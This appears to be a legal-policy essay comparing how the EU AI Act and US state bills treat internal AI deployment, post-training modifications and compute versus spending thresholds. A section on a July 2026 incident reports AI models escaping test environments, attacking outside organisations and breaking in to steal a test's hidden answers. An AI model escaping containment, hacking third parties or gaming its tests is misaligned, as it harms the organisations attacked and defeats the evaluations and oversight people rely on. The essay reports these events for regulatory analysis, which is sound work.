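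Models inside a company often run with fewer restrictions than the products it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal agents that can change the company's code or start training runs. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model never sells it, but runs a hundred copies as a research team that designs the next model. There would be none of the user complaints, press reports or outside studies that would follow a public chat page. A regulator would probably hear about the research team only from the company or one of its employees.

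### The EU's exclusions for research

The EU AI Act excludes research in three places. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

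Articles 2(8) and 3(63) stop protecting a company once it places the model on the market. Article 2(6) has no such limit, so a company that wanted to keep its research agents outside the Act permanently would have to rely on that article.

Pistillo thinks Article 2(6) is too narrow for this, because a general-purpose model that also writes the company's software or answers its legal questions has more than one purpose. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for the boundary between them. REACH counts experiments as scientific if they take place under controlled conditions and use less than a tonne of the substance a year, and counts work on developing a product or scaling up its manufacture as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study deception would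 be scientific research, while using agents to improve the company's training methods would be product-oriented.

Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is large but was not built to develop a product, so scale is a poor test of what counts as science. Purpose is also hard to judge, because agents might discover a new learning method in basic research and the company might then build its next product on it. A company would therefore have some room to describe its most important work as science.

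### Has the company placed its own model on the market?

Even if no research exclusion applies, the EU AI Act's rules for models begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as the first time someone supplies the model in the EU, to users or distributors, as part of a commercial activity. On the most natural reading, a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't supplied it to anyone. The Act's scope provisions support this reading, since they mention "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use, only for systems.

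The main argument for the opposite reading comes from Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo points out that a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company, and that adding them produces an AI system. Once the company puts that system into service for its own use, the recital would bring the underlying model under the Act's rules for models. The hundred research agents would fit this description well.

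Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. That is a good reason not to exclude the systems, but a court could apply the system rules to them without applying the model rules to the models underneath. The system rules would require very little of an internal research agent, because it probably isn't high-risk.

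Recital 97 also says that the model rules should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to their obligations. "Always" could mean that the obligations apply even if the company never releases the model, or only that no model with systemic risk is exempt once it is on the market.

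The European Commission's guidelines count using a model internally as placing it on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using agents to design a model for sale might meet this test, but using them to design another internal model might not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. In September 2026 the Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use "might constitute market placement" and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty.

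Pistillo's reading better fits a law meant to control the most capable models. But it relies on a recital to extend the scope of an article, which would be a weak basis for punishing a company under a ban.

The company's use of the model must also have some connection with the EU. For systems, Pistillo suggests a connection could be enough if staff in a European office use the agents, or use results the agents produced elsewhere. A Californian company might therefore stay outside the Act by keeping the agents and their results away from its European staff.

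### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The Code's risk and security duties begin during development, and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The report on each model must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company that used the trillion model to design its successor would have to disclose this to the AI Office.

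But the report is due only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for internal models is the company's general safety framework, which is much less detailed. If the company never intended to release the trillion model, and internal use didn't count as placing it on the market, the report would never be due. A company would then have to tell the AI Office more about a dangerous model if it planned to sell the model than if it planned to keep it for internal use.

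### How the American texts define "deploy"

The AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, so a developer that uses its own system can be a deployer. The American texts differ on whether a developer deploys a model by using it.

| Text | Meaning of "deploy" | Main duties for a model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not defined, but the bar on dangerous models covered the developer's own use, except for "training or reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance | Safety protocol, security and shutdown capability before training; tests and safeguards before use; no use if the risk is unreasonable |
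| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | "To use a frontier model" or make it foreseeably available to others, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Safety protocol and safeguards before use; no use if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | "To make a frontier model available to a third party", except mainly for development or evaluation | For large developers, a safety framework and regular summaries of risk assessments; for all frontier developers, incident reports |
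| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with a shorter deadline for incident reports and a filing by large developers |

SB 1047 would probably have covered the research team of agents. Its exception applied to training or evaluating the covered model itself, but not to using that model to design another one. On a literal reading, the company would have had to finish testing the trillion model before using it to work on its successor.

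Under SB 53, the company could use the model in this way without ever deploying it, so it would never have to publish a transparency report on the model. Giving outside experts access to test the model wouldn't count as deployment either. SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

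The safety framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". The term would surely cover a hundred agents working around the clock but not one engineer trying out the model for an afternoon. A month-long trial by a team of twenty is harder to classify.

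The summaries are confidential and don't include the underlying test data, which SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. They also note that SB 53 doesn't specify which changes to an internal system require a new disclosure between the regular summaries. If the company sent a summary and a day later let its agents start training runs, the state might not hear about it for three months.

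A start-up with no sales doesn't have to send summaries or write a framework. If it never released its model, it could work directly towards superintelligence in California without routinely telling the state anything about that work.

For large developers, though, SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act, because they can't argue that internal use is entirely outside the law. New York's amended act requires similar summaries, and Illinois's act also covers internal use.

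### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed that two models broke in to steal the hidden answers to a test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed a similar incident in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

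SB 53 was already in force, and it has no general exemption for research. If OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to contain models during tests and then failed to do so, California could have sought a penalty.

But OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, it would have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and not if they had simply found a way out. It is strange that a developer might have to report a model's deception in its own test environment but not an attack on another company.

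SB 1047's ban on dangerous use would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was evaluating the models. But the bill's reporting duty was broader and would probably have given OpenAI 72 hours to notify the Attorney General. The original text of New York's RAISE Act would probably have required a report too. The amended RAISE Act was not yet in force.

Kwon and Casper note that the EU Code's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life cycle. But the Act may not have applied to the test at all, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release.

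The answer could depend on which models were involved. MLex describes them as unreleased, while The Next Web lists OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, among them. If one of the models was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could not easily argue that it was testing that model before placing it on the market. The argument would be much stronger for an unreleased model.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to collect data, which fits a planned trial better than an escape, even though the models attacked a real company. The Commission might do better to argue that the exclusion covered the test but not the attack, since breaking into Hugging Face was not part of anyone's research. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes a similar view, telling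 MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later it gained the power to enforce the model rules. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. By then, another incident involving OpenAI's models, directed at a German website, had also come to light.

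OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the Office's requests to AI companies covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

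On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. Virkkunen said the same day that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Several lawyers disagree and argue that the research exemption puts the tests outside the Act. The European Commission's general guide to the Act gives them some support, since it says that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the regulation. Lagodinsky thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption proved that broad, because the danger arises when the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it.

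Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August, sets out the procedure for cases that may end in a fine.

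According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. This would fit its guidelines, which require providers to manage a model's risks from the start of the main training run. The Commission could prove such a failure more easily for a model that the company later released in the EU, or intended to release there, than for one it meant to use only internally. OpenAI could also object that the attack on Hugging Face took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

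If the Commission succeeds, developers will have to assess the risks of internal research more carefully, but they will still be allowed to do the research. If lawmakers added a ban on superintelligence to Article 5 and wanted it to cover training, they would also have to write an exception to Article 2(8).

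## What happens under each law when an AI is changed after training?

A developer can make an AI much more capable without retraining the model inside it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own scaffolding (the code and tools around the model) and tested each new version. The share of tasks it solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent, while the model's weights stayed frozen. Later versions had better editing tools, handled long inputs better and reviewed their own work. Some of the gain may be specific to this kind of test, because the process selected versions by their scores on it.

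More computation at run time also helps, again without changing the weights. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" whenever a 32-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of only about two problems.

Neither kind of improvement adds to a model's training compute. Other changes do, but the company that makes them may have no duties.

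### Five changes under four laws

The comparison starts from the trillion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer has revenue above $500 million and has released the model in the EU, California and New York. Chips cost $2 an hour and run at half their peak speed, so $1 million buys about 9 × 10^23 operations. The five changes are:

- The developer leaves the weights alone but gives the model new tools and runs a hundred copies as a team of agents.
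- Another firm fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^25 operations, for about $22 million, or with 5 × 10^25, for about $56 million.
- A company spends $6 million, enough for 5.3 × 10^24 operations, to train a small model on the trillion model's outputs.
- An outside firm connects twelve models in one team of agents. Each took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, so all of them are below 10^25.
- The developer trains the model with another 5 × 10^23 operations every week, for about $560,000, and replaces the version in use.

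The table treats SB 1047 as if Newsom had signed it, and the amended RAISE Act as if it were already in force.

| Change | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and run-time computation | The developer must reassess the risks and, under the Code of Practice, probably update its report | The developer needs safeguards before it uses or releases the agents; unclear whether it must repeat its risk assessment | The developer must publish a new report at release if the change is "substantial"; unclear whether it is |
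| Fine-tuning with 2 × 10^25 | No provider duties for the firm, unless it can't find out or estimate the original compute | No developer duties for the firm; the original developer stays responsible | Probably no new duty |
| Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^25 | The firm becomes a provider and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it will pass 4 × 10^25 | The firm becomes a developer, with duties before fine-tuning starts | Probably no new duty |
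| Small model trained on outputs | The company has ordinary model duties at release; systemic-risk duties are possible | No new duty | No new duty |
| Twelve smaller models in one team | The firm has system duties at release, and perhaps high-risk duties from December 2027 | No new duty | No new duty |
| Weekly updates | The developer's existing duties continue for the same model | Yearly reviews and audits; unclear whether each version needs its own assessment | The developer must publish a new report when its own criteria class a version as substantially modified |

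### When new tools count as a new version

The American laws don't settle whether a team of agents is a new version of the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but doesn't define the phrase. It leaves large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. A company could argue that training defines a frontier model, so adding tools doesn't modify it. Others could argue that the act defines an AI model as a kind of "system", and that the developer has clearly modified the system. It would be hard to punish a company that published the narrower test, based on training, and followed it.

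SB 1047 expressly covered copies with new tools, but its assessment duty was less clear. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer had to assess the "covered model" before using either the model or a derivative, so the developer could have argued that its original assessment was enough for the agents. The bar on unreasonable risk would have applied to the agents either way.

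In the EU, computation used to answer customers almost certainly doesn't count towards the AI Act's threshold. The threshold concerns computation used for training, and the recital that explains it refers to activities "prior to deployment". The European Commission does tell providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Read alone, that wording could include the computation that lets an agent work on a problem for longer.

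### A frontier model with no frontier developer

If another firm fine-tunes the trillion model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the new model's total is 1.7 × 10^26. It is a frontier model under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and this firm has used only half the threshold amount.

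On the most natural reading, the firm has no duties and could use almost 10^26 operations of its own before it had any. By contrast, the EU's one-third rule makes it a provider above 4 × 10^25 operations, and SB 1047 would have made it a developer at 3 × 10^25.

A broader reading is possible. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run, so the computing power used in that run might also count toward the total of a firm that builds on it. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that "substantially modify" large models, as well as those that train them, to treat SB 53 as a priority. This caution is sensible, but it is hard to see how a firm "has used" computing power that someone else paid for years earlier.

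The natural reading can leave a frontier model with no responsible developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26. The RAISE Act's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", so the two companies couldn't safely plan this together, but they could still do it independently. A ban with a compute limit would need to count all the training behind a model, whoever did it, and make the company that takes the total over the limit responsible.

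The European Commission also treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's API, the developer might count as the modifier, in which case the firm would not become a provider even after the larger run.

### Merging models and connecting them

The twelve smaller models together took 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above both the European and the American thresholds. But none of the four laws combines the models' training compute when a firm merely connects them with software.

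The European Commission does add up training compute when someone merges models' weights, for example by averaging the numbers in several models to make one. If one developer owned all twelve models and merged them, it would have to notify the Commission of a model with more than ten times the threshold compute. The merged model might be little better than the best of the twelve. If the same models were connected as agents instead, they could divide up a job, check each other's work and use different skills, but each would still count as a separate model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations.

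The outcome is less clear if an outside firm does the merging. Averaging weights takes almost no computation, so the firm would be far below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. But that threshold is only a rough test, so the Commission could still treat the firm as the provider if the merged model was much more capable than the models it was made from.

A firm that connects the models is the provider of an AI system, which may count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission would class a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this approach, a team of agents sold as an office assistant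 could be high-risk, though the firm still wouldn't have systemic-risk duties.

The New York and California laws would impose no duties on the firm, because it only builds on other developers' models. Both laws define a model as a kind of system, so someone could argue that the whole team is one frontier model, trained with 1.08 × 10^26 operations. Even then, the firm would have no duties, because it did none of the training.

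### A small model trained on a large one's outputs

The $6 million model is above the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so the company that releases it has the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright. Whether the company also has systemic-risk duties depends partly on where the trillion model's outputs came from.

The European Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model, but it does count the computation used to generate private training data. The trillion model needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 in all, for each token it writes. Suppose the $6 million pays only for training the small model. Generating 2.4 trillion tokens of training text would add

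2 × (1 × 10^12) × (2.4 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the same outputs were already public, the company wouldn't have to count them, although the small model would learn exactly as much from them.

Who trains the small model may also matter. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from its large pre-training run as part of the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where a model ends. On this reading, if the trillion model's own developer distilled a small model from it, the small model would share the larger one's systemic-risk status. But the Commission's rules for counting compute allow for a "parent" model separate from the distilled one, which supports treating the small model on its own. A rival with access only to the trillion model's outputs would have a much stronger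 case for separate treatment.

In New York, the distillation clause that might have covered the small model is no longer in the RAISE Act.

### A model that is never finished

When the developer updates the trillion model every week, the EU treats every version as the same model, however much training the updates involve. This helps regulators because the developer can't escape its duties by claiming that last month's model no longer exists.

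But the same rule can delay those duties. Developers have extra time to comply for models released before August 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines apply that extra time to a model's entire life cycle. A model released in July 2025 could therefore keep its August 2027 deadline despite weekly updates, while a company that released an equally capable new model in September 2025 had to comply at once.

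SB 53 and the RAISE Act have the opposite problem, because whether a developer must publish a new report depends on how much the model has changed. Each update adds only about 0.4 per cent to the original training compute, but after a year the updates add up to 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than a fifth of the original. Neither act specifies whether the developer should compare a new version with last week's or with the one in its last published report. A developer that compares each version only with the one before may never find a substantial modification.

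SB 1047 would have required developers to reassess their safeguards every year. It would also have required an assessment before a developer used any derivative, which could have meant a new assessment every week for a model updated weekly. It is unclear whether the computing power used for those updates would have been added together. If so, the total would have reached 3 × 10^25 operations after 60 weeks, and the developer would have had a new covered model.

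### Do training thresholds still make sense?

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI rely too heavily on the link between pretraining and capability. When companies improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, regulators could identify the few companies with enough chips and roughly predict what the next model would do. If progress comes increasingly from reasoning at run time, regulators can no longer rely on a training threshold to find the most capable AI. More companies might also reach the frontier, and regulators would have trouble watching them all.

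When Caputo wrote, several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and one explanation was a shortage of text. He cites an estimate that the world's supply is about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models used about 15 trillion. He says progress through pretraining may end, but his argument holds even if it continues, because a threshold becomes less reliable once two models with the same training compute can differ greatly due to what their developers add afterwards.

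The laws already address part of his concern. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count that computation, as does the EU in its measure of cumulative training compute. His concern still applies to computation at run time and to better scaffolding, which may need hardly any extra computation.

Caputo suggests counting all the computation used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies could also report customers whose run-time use passed a limit set above the model's training compute. He admits that this would be more intrusive and might not work technically. For the team of a hundred agents, it would also be far too slow. The trillion model would have to write 60 trillion tokens before its run-time computation equalled its training compute:

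(1.2 × 10^26) ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^13 tokens.

If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second continuously, the team would need about 190 years to reach the limit, and a hundred thousand agents would need about ten weeks. Agents also read text, which would shorten these times, but a limit of this kind would still apply mainly to enormous deployments and not to a small team with excellent scaffolding.

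A better reply to Caputo is that a law can use training compute to select models and then require tests of what people can do with them. The EU's Code of Practice does this by requiring providers that follow it to test their models with the tools and scaffolding people are likely to use.

This answers Caputo's objection for models already above the threshold. It helps little with the small distilled model or the twelve connected models, because nobody has to run the tests if no model is in the systemic-risk class. The American laws are weaker even above the threshold, because they let companies design their own tests.

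Testing before release also has limits. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office vending machine, which it did at a loss. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The good result in Anthropic's offices did not predict how the agents would behave around different people.

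### Is the model that was tested the one now running?

A regulator that relies on a test also needs to know which version the company tested. When a company publishes weights, anyone can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. But customers who use a model through a company's servers see only its name, and the company can change the weights, standing instructions, filters or reasoning settings without changing that name.

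*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, it remained unclear which version had made the images and which one xAI later released to fix the problem.

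OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to some replies, which is supposed to help users notice such changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of these fingerprints over two months, across six model names. No name had a fingerprint stable enough to identify a single configuration, even when the name referred to a dated version that was meant to stay fixed. A fingerprint might change only because the company changed its servers, and an outsider can't tell that from a change that made the model more dangerous.

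They propose two remedies. The first is cryptographic attestation, which would require the company's cooperation. Secure equipment in its data centre would confirm which configuration was running, for example by signing a hash of the weights. The second is behavioural fingerprinting, in which an outsider with ordinary access would regularly send the model the same questions and look for changes in its answers. A company that knew or guessed the questions could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

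A hash of the weights would not be enough for the team of agents, because it would stay the same if the company added tools or let the agents work for longer. The attestation would also have to cover the scaffolding and run-time settings used in the test. SB 1047 would have required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure, but repeating it exactly proves little if they can't confirm that they are testing the same system. A regulator enforcing a compute limit would also need training records, because the amount of computation used to produce the weights can't be determined from a hash.

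## Should the trigger be the company instead of the model?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law apply to any company that spends enough on advanced AI research, whatever models it has trained. A regulator then wouldn't have to decide whether the team of a hundred agents is a new model, because the developer would have duties for everything it built. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office. The paper came out in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. A bill introduced in Congress a year later has a similar spending test but also keeps the compute test.

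### Why training compute is a weak trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on proxies but, like Caputo, argue that training compute is becoming a poor proxy for capability. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

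Training compute is also getting harder to define. If a training run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, a regulator must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the regulator can no longer separate training from use.

The hardest case is AI that does AI research. Suppose the hundred agents, running on the trillion-parameter model, discover a model design that needs a tenth of the usual training computation. The company uses it to train an equally capable model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The new model is far below the American threshold, although a model above the threshold made it possible. A law could cover models developed this way, but then someone would have to work out how much of the discovery came from the agents rather than human researchers.

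Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, and the European Commission's guidelines already settle some of them. But they expect the answers to differ between states, so that one state's law would cover a model that another's didn't. That hasn't happened so far, since California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect regulators to spend scarce time auditing companies that try to stay just below the threshold.

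A law could instead apply once a model showed a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. But researchers disagree about how to measure such properties, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. This trigger would also discourage testing, because a company that never looked for deception could stay outside the law. A ban on superintelligence would create the same incentive if it applied only after a company's own tests had shown that its model was superintelligent.

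Some dangers don't come from any particular model, so rules about how a company handles its models wouldn't prevent them. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method and build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. These dangers are a good reason to give companies broader duties, but a law can do that and still use a compute trigger. SB 53, for example, uses a compute trigger and requires large developers to give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously.

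### Why not regulate uses?

The EU's high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this approach is poorly suited to frontier AI. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, the businesses that use it usually can't detect or fix the problem, and the model may deceive them. Legislators would also have to predict the dangerous uses of a technology that may create new kinds of work.

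They also argue that use-based laws can cost more than they appear to. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect people's access to things such as jobs, loans or insurance. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a firm advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which chooses who sees the advertisement.

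The Texas bill is better evidence against loose drafting than against use-based rules in general, since a legislature can list uses more narrowly and exempt minor tasks. The point about training is a stronger objection to use-based rules, especially for superintelligence, because a model could escape during testing, before anyone had put it to a prohibited use.

### A spending test of $1 billion

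American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with rules that depend on facts such as their size, but it approves drugs one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is because a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks, because if a developer uses a badly behaved model to train its other models or to watch for intruders, one failure can spread through everything it makes.

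Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train models with broad abilities at or above the level of a typical person. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

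Spending is a better sign of danger than revenue, which may come mostly from phones or advertising. Under the sample text, the well-funded start-up with no sales would have full duties as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year, perhaps before it had trained a model.

But a company can train a very large model for much less than $1 billion. At $2 a chip-hour, training the trillion model costs about $135 million, so a company with a research budget of $500 million a year could train it without being covered by the law.

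The sample text may also fail to cover agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to move away from model triggers partly because scaffolding can make a system more dangerous, yet their text counts only work intended to develop or train models. A firm that spent $2 billion a year building agents on other companies' models could argue that it did no covered research. Drafters could fix this by adding AI systems to the definition.

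### What a covered company would have to do

The two men say they might disagree about the exact duties, so they describe only a range. The lightest duties would require only disclosure. The heaviest would resemble nuclear plant regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. In between, a law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions.

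Ball and Ramakrishnan give the most detailed proposal for disclosure. The company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any model or system it was training, storing or using, along with its tests and precautions. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm.

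This would help with the weekly updates and the team of agents. Under SB 53, the developer can argue that neither is a "substantially modified" model, but a company-wide duty would require it to disclose a large gain in capability, however achieved. Someone would still have to judge which gains were large, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that measuring capabilities would remain difficult.

### Copies, small developers and governments

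A spending test works badly against cheap copies. A rival that trains a small model on the trillion model's outputs for $6 million is far below $1 billion. A compute threshold misses this rival too, but a law that regulates models can at least cover a model because of where it came from, as New York's original distillation clause did.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue it would still be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced systems would continue to create risks that others didn't. For dangerous models behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer." A second company-based scheme might work if only a few firms made such models. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries.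 Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

That reply is reasonable for a disclosure law, which does some good even if it misses a few developers. It is much weaker for a ban, which fails if even one company the law doesn't cover builds a superintelligent system.

Some legislators are trying to make copying harder. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes a measure that would let AI companies and security researchers share information about distillation by foreign adversaries. The measure might help developers block some copying, but the spending test would still miss anyone who succeeded in copying a model.

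A company test would be hard to apply to government laboratories, which may have no revenue and a secret budget. An American statute can't impose duties on a foreign state, whether it uses a company test or a compute threshold. In an international agreement, a compute limit would be easier to apply to governments than a company test, because inspectors could check the chips in a state data centre.

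Sometimes no single company owns the dangerous capability. One company might publish a model's weights, a second might fine-tune them, and a third might connect the result to a dozen other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat related companies that act in concert as one, but these three are unrelated, and each could spend far less than $1 billion.

They have a better answer to deliberate restructuring, in which a developer spreads its research across several companies to keep each below the threshold. Courts can already disregard a company's separate legal status when its owners abuse it. Labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer, and bank regulators look at who controls whom. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would be obvious. This seems right for a well-known developer, but a new laboratory that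 several investors funded through separate companies would be harder to spot.

### Why SB 53 uses both tests

A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that it could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and impose duties on the whole company. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step.

SB 53 combines a model trigger with a company trigger. Its compute test decides whether the law applies at all, so a company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under it if it has never started to train a frontier model. The revenue test then determines which developers have heavier duties. Some of these duties, such as the report at release, concern a particular model, while others, such as the safety framework, concern the company.

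The compute test keeps out rich companies that don't build advanced AI, and the revenue test spares developers that might struggle to pay for the heavier duties. But a company can avoid those duties by failing either test.

There are good reasons to keep a compute test. It identifies which of a company's projects the regulator should examine, whereas a spending test identifies only the company. It can also catch a developer that spends little of its own money, for instance because a partner lends it chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold that legislators set today. They worry that the law would then cover too many lesser models, but a regulator could reduce that problem by raising the threshold.

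### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this draft, unlike the state laws, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Seven weeks later, the two representatives and four cosponsors introduced its frontier AI section as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

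The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped the revenue test for basic duties and set up three tiers. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier in the July text | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
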